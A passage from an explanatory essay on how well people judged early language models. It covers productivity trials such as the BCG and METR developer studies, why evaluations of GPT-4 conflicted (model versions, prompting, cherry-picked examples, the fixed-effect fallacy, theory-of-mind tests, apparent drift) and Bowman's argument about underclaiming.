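In a second study, people marked the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said that they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to many of the anagrams, both of which are quick to check. In the other tasks, they often marked wrong answers as correct. They could recognise hard questions, but did not become suspicious enough of the answers to make up for the models' higher error rate on them. Most participants were not experts, so specialists would probably have caught more of the errors in science.

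Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length, as the leading models now do. Later studies suggest that some of the pattern persisted, but they did not test whether people could catch the errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from about 14 simple benchmarks and checked every remaining error by hand. Almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. On most of the original benchmarks, however, more than half of the apparent errors came from bad questions or wrong answer keys, so some reports of models failing at easy tasks were probably mistaken.

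Models also remained sensitive to wording. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 was the most reliable model tested, but its score fell by 18.3% on subtly varied prompts. A user who saw it follow one instruction could still be wrong to expect it to follow a very similar one.

Asking a model whether it can do a task helps somewhat. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, without any hidden reasoning. All of them overestimated how often they would succeed, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. A user would therefore learn more from comparing a model's estimates for two tasks than from taking either estimate at face value.

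## Could people at work tell how much the models helped them?

To judge how much a chatbot helped with a task, workers would need to know how the same task would have gone without it. They know the work and see the results, but hardly anyone does a task both ways. Researchers get around this by letting a random half of the workers use the tool, or by allowing it on a random half of the tasks, and comparing the averages.

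Several teams did this with the models of 2023 and mostly found large gains. These results are evidence about productivity, but they are direct evidence about perception only if the researchers also asked workers how much they thought the tool had helped. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had measured both the actual and the perceived effect in the same people and in the same terms.

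### Writing and customer support

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang paid 453 college-educated professionals in January and February 2023 to do two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. People from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing how they had been written.

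On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (about 40%) less. Graders also scored the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people offered it did not use it, while 10 to 20% of the control group did.

The participants added very little to ChatGPT's output. A third of those in the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first reply unedited. Another 53% said they had edited the text, but most of them spent two minutes or less on it after pasting it in, and those who spent longer got no better marks. Raw ChatGPT output scored as well as the texts of people who had used it.

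Users rated ChatGPT's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 straight after the experiment. Two weeks later, those who were using it in their real jobs gave it 3.66. So people noticed that it helped, and they seem to have noticed that it helped less with longer and more complicated work. These ratings don't show whether they knew how much time it saved them. The experiment's tasks also suited ChatGPT unusually well, as Noy and Zhang acknowledge. They required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company, so an invented source would have done a participant little harm.

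Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents doing their normal jobs at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the study covered 5,179 agents, and *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that those with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled gained little. *Empowering Business Transformation* also mentions higher customer satisfaction, but *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which cites the later, published version of the study, reports little change on average.

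The 14% figure measures output, not what the agents believed. It does suggest one way accurate observers could disagree. A newcomer who found the assistant very useful and an expert colleague who found it nearly useless could both have been right about their own work.

### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

The best-known trial of GPT-4 at work took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) used the trial to introduce the idea of a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model may be able to do one task but not another that looks equally hard to people. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the paper with new grades.

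The 758 participants made up about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The researchers split them between two experiments. In the first, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and answered 18 questions about it, which involved tasks such as listing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could give useful answers to such questions from simple prompts.

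In the second experiment, 373 consultants had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to have everything they needed, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers adapted the case from BCG's job interviews and revised it several times, so that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance.

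In each experiment, a random third of the consultants worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
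| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe questions, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and their answers better. The size of the improvement in quality is less certain. It was more than 40% in the working paper and about 32% in the published version, which used new graders. Scores from graders with experience in footwear design showed gains of 36% and 39% in the two GPT-4 groups, while scores from GPT-4 showed gains of 17% and 19%. These percentages also depend on where the scale starts. If the same marks had run from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, a 30% gain would have been 39%.

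Weaker consultants appeared to gain the most. In the working paper, consultants first did a preliminary task without AI. Of those then given GPT-4, consultants who had scored in the bottom half improved on their earlier scores by 43%, and those in the top half by 17%. Part of that difference is probably an artefact, because some people score low on a first task through bad luck and would do better on a second one even without help.

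On the brand case, most of the control group found the right answer without GPT-4, and the two groups that had it were right 19 percentage points less often. The people in those two groups were professionals doing a kind of task they knew, and they didn't have to use GPT-4's answer.

Training in prompting slightly improved consultants' answers in the shoe experiment, but on the brand case the trained consultants were right 60% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who had GPT-4 without the training. The difference on the brand case is only suggestive, since a gap of that size would occur by chance in somewhat under one in ten such experiments. A plausible explanation is that the training made people rely on the model more. In the shoe experiment, it led consultants to copy more of GPT-4's output. Copying was associated with better marks there, but it would do harm wherever the output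 was wrong.

The coherence scores may help explain why the errors went unnoticed. Graders who did not know the right answer judged how clear and persuasive each recommendation was, and they preferred those written with GPT-4 whether or not they were correct. By the researchers' estimates, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while right ones written without it averaged 5.95. Only about 20 people in the control group got the case wrong, so the estimate for wrong answers is rough.

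### Can anyone know in advance which side a task is on?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected GPT-4 to fail on the brand case because they had designed the case that way and tested it. So people can know in advance that a task lies outside the frontier. But the researchers tested the model on a problem whose answer they already knew, and a consultant with a new client doesn't have the answer. A firm could test a model on its old cases, but this would help only if new cases resembled them in the ways that affect the model's performance, which are often not obvious to people.

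Part of the difficulty is that the published version defines the frontier by how AI assistance affects people's performance, which improves inside the frontier and gets worse outside it. By that definition, AI always does harm outside the frontier, and nobody can tell which side a task is on until people have tried it with and without AI. The claim that AI does harm there becomes testable if "outside" means that the model gets the task wrong when someone just pastes in the instructions. The trial then shows that skilled people can do worse with a model that fails in this way. GPT-4 may still have been able to solve the case, since the researchers designed the case to require guidance from the user. A consultant who pointed GPT-4 to the right passages in the interviews might have been inside the frontier while a colleague with the same case was outside it.

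The trial also does not show how common such tasks are. It included one task outside the frontier, which the researchers chose for that reason, and the plan they registered before the experiment did not mention a jagged frontier. The trial did not directly test whether consultants could tell which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong, either. For that, the researchers would have had to show them both kinds of task and ask.

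People could probably have predicted, to some extent, where the model would help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI helped people more with creating content than with making decisions, and the brand case called for a decision. But that pattern is only a crude guide, and it can go out of date because a task beyond one model may be within the abilities of a newer one.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

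*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that directly tested how well programmers could judge AI's effect on their work. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had contributed to them for five years on average. Each listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These tools were well ahead of the chatbots of 2023.

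The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They adjusted for the difficulty of the jobs, because the ones on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. The developers expected S to be −24%. After the study, they estimated that it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the design of the study, were further off than the developers.

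| | Minutes with AI for a job that takes 100 without |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The measured times also came from the developers, who wrote down how long each job had taken. Most of them recorded their screens as well. The developers still believed that they had been faster, even though their own times showed a slowdown.

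The developers could tell long jobs from short ones, since their forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. A difference of a fifth is much harder to notice, because each developer did only about 15 jobs, which ranged from minutes to hours. That would explain errors in both directions, but not a shared error in AI's favour. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. Some said that the work took less effort with AI, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, though the trial did not test this.

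### How far does the result reach?

Many readers took the trial as proof that AI slows programmers down. Willison objected that the result mainly reflected a steep learning curve, since 56% of the developers had never used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor, who had worked 38% faster with AI. But *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) explains that a second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told the researchers that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Including both developers reduces the estimated speed-up for experienced users to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the question. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the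 first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The choice of setting is a better objection to the general claim. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and their developers knew a great deal about them that was not written down. AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

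These objections matter less for the finding about perception. Even if the true slowdown were 2%, the low end of the 95% confidence interval (2% to 39%), the developers' estimate of a 20% saving would have been 22 percentage points too favourable. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than the slowdown itself. But the evidence comes from 16 experts working on code they knew well. Someone who used ChatGPT in 2023 to write a press release in half the usual time may have judged the benefit more accurately.

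METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, AI seemed to save time. In February, METR (2026) estimated that it changed completion times by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The true saving is therefore likely to be larger than these estimates.

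*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the new data, estimated a time saving of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers may have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were wrong about how much.

### More code, fewer extra releases

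People can also disagree about how much AI helps because they count different things. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

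| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer who looks at lines of code will see a far larger increase than the 30% seen by a customer waiting for a new version. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had grown overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch had not increased.

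Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and publish the code AI writes. Suppose a release takes 40 hours, half of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the release takes 24 hours, and the team can publish 1.67 times as many releases. Even if the coding took no time, output could only double.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article, that agents working alone cannot publish releases, so they add to the count of commits but not releases. Excluding these agents, commits rose by 140% and releases by about 30%, which is still a wide gap. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to, and the researchers had only indirect evidence of quality. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project.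 The researchers matched them with people who had been equally active over the previous 12 weeks, which reduces this problem but, unlike random assignment, does not remove it.

Demirer and colleagues measured only productivity and did not ask developers how much they thought AI had helped. Their result still shows why the wording of such a question matters. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. A dashboard that would once have taken a week may now take an hour, but this doesn't save a week's work if nobody would have built it without AI.

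Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or simply more cautious.

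## Why did experts testing the same models report opposite results?

In 2023, researchers published opposite findings about what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do, even though they could repeat a question, change one word of it and compare the answers. They had often used different versions of the models, prompted them differently, made a different number of attempts or chosen different questions. Several of the best-known disputes look much smaller once these differences are taken into account.

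### Different models under one name

Early in 2023 Christian Terwiesch, who teaches operations management at the Wharton business school, gave ChatGPT questions from his final exam. He found its answer to one, about the bottleneck in an iron ore factory, correct and "superbly explained", according to the school's publication Knowledge at Wharton. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took a question on which he had given ChatGPT an A+ and rewrote it with a different story but the same underlying problem. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) reported that ChatGPT's answer to the new version was incoherent.

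Mitchell tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5. In a brief test, a reader who commented under *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* tried her prompt on GPT-4 and got the right answer every time. GPT-4 had probably not memorised her version, because she wrote about it in February 2023, long after most of GPT-4's training data ended. Her finding was correct for GPT-3.5 but apparently did not hold for GPT-4, which came out a month later.

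Mitchell discussed the problem on The Jim Rutt Show at the end of March, and the episode's transcript, *Transcript of Currents 088*, includes a similar case. The host had asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to list the ten most prominent guests on his show. Eight of the ten people GPT-3.5 listed had never appeared on it, while GPT-4 got nine out of ten right. Mitchell complained that outsiders could not properly check OpenAI's exam results, because they had only restricted access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT and could not use the model that OpenAI had tested.

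A newer version did not always make much difference, though. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reported that GPT-4 earned only about 17% more points than GPT-3.5 on one university's exam. A professor at the University of Rochester reported that ChatGPT had scored 0 out of 90 on questions from a second-year economics course. Several readers blamed the old version, so one of them gave the questions to GPT-4, which scored 4, according to the professor's *GPT-4 Fails Economics*.

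People still confuse versions in this way. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described two groups who were talking past each other. One group had tried a free or outdated version of ChatGPT and laughed at its mistakes. The other paid for the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, and had seen them restructure whole programs or find security flaws on their own. One of Karpathy's examples was ChatGPT's voice mode, which got very simple questions wrong in popular videos. Willison pointed out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, although people might expect an assistant they can speak with to be the best one.

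Karpathy also thought the two groups were asking for different things. Models had improved most in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can use the results in training. They had improved less at giving advice or helping with ordinary writing. Two people with the same subscription could therefore form very different opinions of the models.

### How the tester asked, and how the tester marked the reply

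Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out what a model can do, including the wording of the prompt, worked examples, tools and repeated tries. Its effect is easiest to see when the model and the questions stay the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The revised paper used 500 prime and 500 composite numbers, so guessing would score about 50%. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 59.6% when asked just for the answer and 84.0% on the same numbers with chain-of-thought prompting.

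Two researchers could have tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers and reported opposite results without either making a mistake in the experiment. One who asked only whether a number was prime would have reported that GPT-4 could barely tell primes from other numbers, while one who also asked for the steps would have reported that it usually could.

Results also depend on how answers are marked. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" first and then work through the steps. Chen and colleagues describe one reply that got the steps right and correctly concluded that 17077 is a prime number, but counted as wrong because it began with "No". Someone reading the whole reply might have given it some credit, or might have objected that a user could not know which answer to believe.

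Researchers choose prompts to suit their purpose. OpenAI wanted to know how well GPT-4 could do on exams, so it gave the model solved examples first. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know which tasks were harder for it than others, so they asked for answers directly. Both choices make sense, but readers who see only "GPT-4 scored 80%" or "GPT-4 scored 2%" cannot tell how much help the model had. More help does not always raise the score, either. Wu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it worse at addition in base 8.

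### Examples chosen to impress or to embarrass

*Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes two stacking puzzles given to GPT-4. The Microsoft researchers who saw an early form of general intelligence in the model asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It sensibly suggested laying the laptop flat on the eggs to make a platform for the next layer. Mitchell then gave it the same kind of puzzle with a marshmallow, a toothpick, a full glass of water and some pudding in a bowl. GPT-4 suggested sticking the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on the toothpick and balancing the full glass on the marshmallow.

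Each of them is one answer to one question, so together they do not show how often GPT-4 would give sensible advice about stacking things. Suppose a model gets half of such puzzles right. One speaker wants three good answers to show that the model is clever, and another wants three absurd ones to show that it is stupid. If they both look through the same ten replies, they will both find enough examples 89% of the time. Their audiences will then come away with opposite beliefs, even though neither speaker invented or altered anything.

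More trials would prevent this if the researcher reported all of them. But even hundreds of trials can mislead if they all share a detail that affects the model's answers.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, trace many conflicting results to a mistake psychologists have known about since the 1970s. Suppose that people type nouns and verbs equally fast on average. A researcher tests many people on the same 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the nouns happen to be easier to type. The results will show that people type nouns faster, and adding more participants will only make this look more certain. But it is true only of those 40 words, and a second researcher with a different list could find the opposite. Both have committed the fixed-effect fallacy by ignoring that their choice of words, like their choice of participants, was a source of random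 variation.

Ball and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with prompts. They gave GPT-4 lists that repeated two words, such as "mango" and "peach", in random order, and asked how many times the first word appeared. Then they changed one detail at a time, testing each version on 500 new lists.

| Items in the list | Question, then list | Same, with "airedale" and "aspidistra" | Same, with about 70% mangoes | List, then question |
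|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 31.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

With 20 items, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% of the time when it came after. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.482 × 0.518 / 500) = 0.044

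or about four percentage points. A researcher who used only the first wording would therefore have been confident that the true figure was between 44% and 53%, and a colleague with the second wording would have found a figure 28 points higher. The formula is correct, but it allows only for chance in which lists the researcher happened to draw. It cannot allow for a wording that the researcher never changed.

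The effects are also hard to predict. Raising the share of mangoes to about 70% made GPT-4 less accurate on lists of up to 20 items and more accurate on longer ones. On lists of 21 numbers, attaching a person's name to each number cut its sorting accuracy from 88% to 15% but raised its accuracy at finding the median, the middle value, from 36% to 66%. People usually find a median by sorting the list, so they would expect the two tasks to become harder together. In multiplication, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when a four-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 69% of the time when it came after.

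Ball and colleagues conclude that whether GPT-4 can count has no yes-or-no answer, and that a score applies only to the setup that produced it. They asked their questions plainly and did not test whether chain-of-thought prompting would have made the scores more stable. This limits what their results show about GPT-4 at its best, but it does not weaken their criticism of other studies, many of which relied on one wording.

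The problem affects favourable results as much as unfavourable ones. Ball and colleagues point out that a new exam may differ from last year's in the ways that matter to students but keep details that affect only a model's performance. As one remedy, Mitchell cites a proposal by the cognitive scientist Michael Frank to give a model several variations of each question and to vary the underlying concept systematically, as psychologists do when testing whether a child has really learned something. She adds that AI researchers rarely did this.

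### Can a model work out what someone else believes?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test children for it with stories in which someone has a false belief. The Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 a story about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside. GPT-3 completed a sentence about the bag's contents with "popcorn" and one about Sam's belief with "chocolate". Heaven reported that in February 2023 Kosinski suggested theory of mind might have emerged in the model as a by-product of its training.

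Within weeks, Ullman (2023) objected in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which made small changes to the stories. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. In another she could not read. Sam should not believe the label in either version, but the model often answered as if she did.

These results can both be true, because Kosinski and Ullman used different stories. They disagreed about how much weight each result deserved. Kosinski relied on how many standard tasks the model solved, as a psychologist would with a child. Ullman argued that striking failures should count for more than a good average. He had a good reason, since a model may have read many versions of the standard story, and a question about a transparent bag is a fair test. But a few failures on stories designed to make the model fail do not show how often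 it would fail on other stories.

Kosinski later tested 11 models on 40 new stories, written by an assistant who did not know what he hoped to find. In July 2023 Mitchell described GPT-4 as solving nearly all of them. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the version published in 2024, GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the classic tests do not measure it, and a sceptic could easily accept the second possibility.

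To find out why the altered stories caused trouble, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They concluded that models often fail because they do not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. If so, the failures came partly from reasoning about containers rather than beliefs, and Ullman's test also measured something other than theory of mind.

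*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with a large group of people on a range of tests, which the models took in several sessions. People and models got nearly everything right on the false-belief test. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories in which characters do not mean what they say. But both GPT models did badly at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends someone because the speaker does not know something. LLaMA2 did better than people on the faux pas test, though it was the weakest model on most of the others.

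A researcher who used only the irony test would have ranked GPT-4 above people, while one who used only the faux pas test would have ranked it below both people and LLaMA2. LLaMA2's success on the faux pas test was also doubtful. The review *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* explains that the model may just have tended to say that speakers did not know things, which happens to be the right answer in a faux pas story.

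Tests of reasoning by analogy also gave conflicting results. The psychologist Taylor Webb wrote new puzzles in which the solver had to continue a pattern of digits, and GPT-3 did better than a group of undergraduates on some of his tests. GPT-4 did worse than people on Mitchell's test, which used coded grids of coloured shapes. Heaven reported that Mitchell thought Webb's study was well done but objected that turning pictures into digits had removed the visual part of the problem. GPT-3 also gave absurd answers to a puzzle about moving gumballs from one bowl to another, which Webb said children can easily solve.

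In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland looked inside a model to see how it solved false-belief stories. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model with public weights. Some of its attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, tracked whether a description still matched the current state of the world. They did this both for a character's false belief and for an outdated photograph, which involves no one's beliefs. So this model used a general method that was neither pure memory nor specific to other minds, although Sahin and colleagues leave open that it also did something specific to beliefs. It is unknown whether GPT-4 worked the same way.

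### Did GPT-4 get worse?

By the summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. In July, Chen and colleagues seemed to confirm this, reporting that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this a complete reversal in apparent accuracy. On the same test, GPT-3.5, the free model, had improved from 7.4% to 86.8%, so its users could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

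Narayanan and Kapoor criticised this test for containing only primes, after finding that the June version did better on composite numbers. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's score still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

The two corrected tests differ because the researchers chose their composite numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* used composites with no factor below 30. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are that difficult, and more than half are even. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites. If the March version recognised 97.6% of the primes, as in the first test, its overall score of 84.0% means it also recognised about 70% of the composites. On Narayanan and Kapoor's harder composites, it almost always answered "prime". It probably spotted numbers with an obvious factor and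 called everything else prime. The June version called almost everything composite.

GPT-4 did get worse at this task on an ordinary mix of numbers, but that does not show it had lost an ability. Its replies averaged 821 characters in March, when it wrote out steps as asked, and fewer than four in June, when it answered only "Yes" or "No" despite the request. The March version had scored only 59.6% when it was not asked to write out steps, so leaving them out could account for about three quarters of the fall.

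The programming results are even less alarming. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the site that ran the programs could not process. The original study did not check whether the code between the marks worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of ability, since people spend a long time finding prompts that work and may have to start again. OpenAI denied having made GPT-4 worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a popular explanation for the complaints, that people notice more of a model's faults the longer they use it. The model's behaviour may have changed while users were also noticing more of its faults.

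### What one success shows, and what one failure shows

If a capability is what a model can do when prompted reasonably, one success can establish it, but a failure can't rule it out, because a better prompt might have worked. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, asks whether chatbots that wrongly answered a question about relabelled chess pieces would have done better if told to focus. It leaves the question open, but notes that people also do better when they concentrate.

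This argument is sound only if the model could not have succeeded in some easier way. The March version of GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of the primes largely because it answered "prime" whenever a number had no obvious factor. LLaMA2 may have recognised faux pas in much the same way. The problem also has to be new to the model, which could otherwise repeat a memorised answer.

GPT-4's multiplication meets these conditions. Ball and colleagues found that it correctly multiplied two four-digit numbers in 16 of 500 tries (3.2%). Luck does not explain this. Even if GPT-4 always got the first two and last two digits of an eight-digit product right by a shortcut, it would guess the other four correctly only once in 10,000 tries. So GPT-4 had some ability to multiply four-digit numbers, but it was too unreliable to use for that.

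The value of a rare success depends on whether the user can recognise it. If a model writes a working program one time in twenty, 20 independent tries will produce at least one working program 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). That may be good enough for a user with a reliable automatic test. A user without one gets, on average, 19 bad programs and one good one, with no way to tell which is which. For multiplication, the simplest check is a calculator, which gives the answer without the model.

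Failures can also be strong evidence if there are enough of them. When Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply two five-digit numbers, it got all 500 products wrong. If its true success rate had been 0.6% or more, the chance of 500 failures would have been less than 5%. This applies only to the wording they used, but anyone who thinks another prompt would have worked can try it and report the result. Otherwise, no evidence could refute the objection that the model was asked badly. A prompt is also of little help to ordinary users if only an expert who already knows the answer can find it, after many attempts.

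Whether a model's rare successes or rare failures matter more depends on why someone is testing it. A person who worries that criminals could use a model to break into computers should care about rare successes, because a criminal can try many times and will know when an attack has worked, while a hospital should care about rare failures. In 2023, researchers asking whether a model could ever do a task and researchers asking whether it could do the task reliably often wrote as if they were answering the same question.

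### Claiming too little and claiming too much

A year before ChatGPT came out, Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that researchers who were tired of hype had started to understate what language models could do. One of his examples is a 2017 study that found that small additions to a reading test confused software but not people. The best system in that study scored 39 out of 100 on the hardest version of the test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but researchers were still citing the old result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also randomly sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models, and none had tested a model released after the summer of 2019. Anyone who read widely in the field would therefore have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

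Bowman also objected to how people cited tests made up entirely of questions that some model had got wrong. That model scores zero on such a test however good it is, and similar models will also do badly. These tests can help find weaknesses, but their scores do not measure ability.

He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best one available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. This rule would have helped readers in 2023. Mitchell's business-school result would have needed a note about GPT-4 within about a month, and Ullman would have had to state that he had set out to challenge the model.

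Bowman deliberately proposed no such rule for successes. Developers try to keep a model's strengths and fix its weaknesses in the next one, so he expected reports of success to stay true longer than reports of failure. The drift in GPT-4's answers about prime numbers is a small exception.

Understating what models can do also causes practical problems. Bowman gives the example of a company that uses a model and can see that it works. If a researcher tells the company that the model understands nothing, it will have little reason to listen when the same researcher correctly warns that the model is biased. Bowman also thought that society could not prepare for more powerful systems if experts kept denying progress that had already occurred.

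He also said that hype was real, and harmful because it encourages people to use systems in settings where mistakes do serious damage. As an example, he cited a well-known 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human level, which he considered a severe exaggeration. The computer scientist Natalie Shapira likewise told Heaven that the tests of 2023 made the models seem more capable than they were. There was also evidence for this from ordinary use. In August 2023 a team at Purdue University found inaccuracies in more than half of ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, according to *A test of artificial intelligence*, an article in Nature.

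Small changes in wording continued to cause errors after 2023. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a recent essay by Mitchell, describes research at Apple that added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. The small ones still count toward the total, so their size is irrelevant. In 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems of this kind than on the originals. That is a fair warning against trusting a benchmark score. But the essay does not name the models, so a reader in late 2026 cannot apply Bowman's rule to check whether they were the best of their time or how they compare with the ones people use now.

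## How much of the disagreement was about what counts as understanding?

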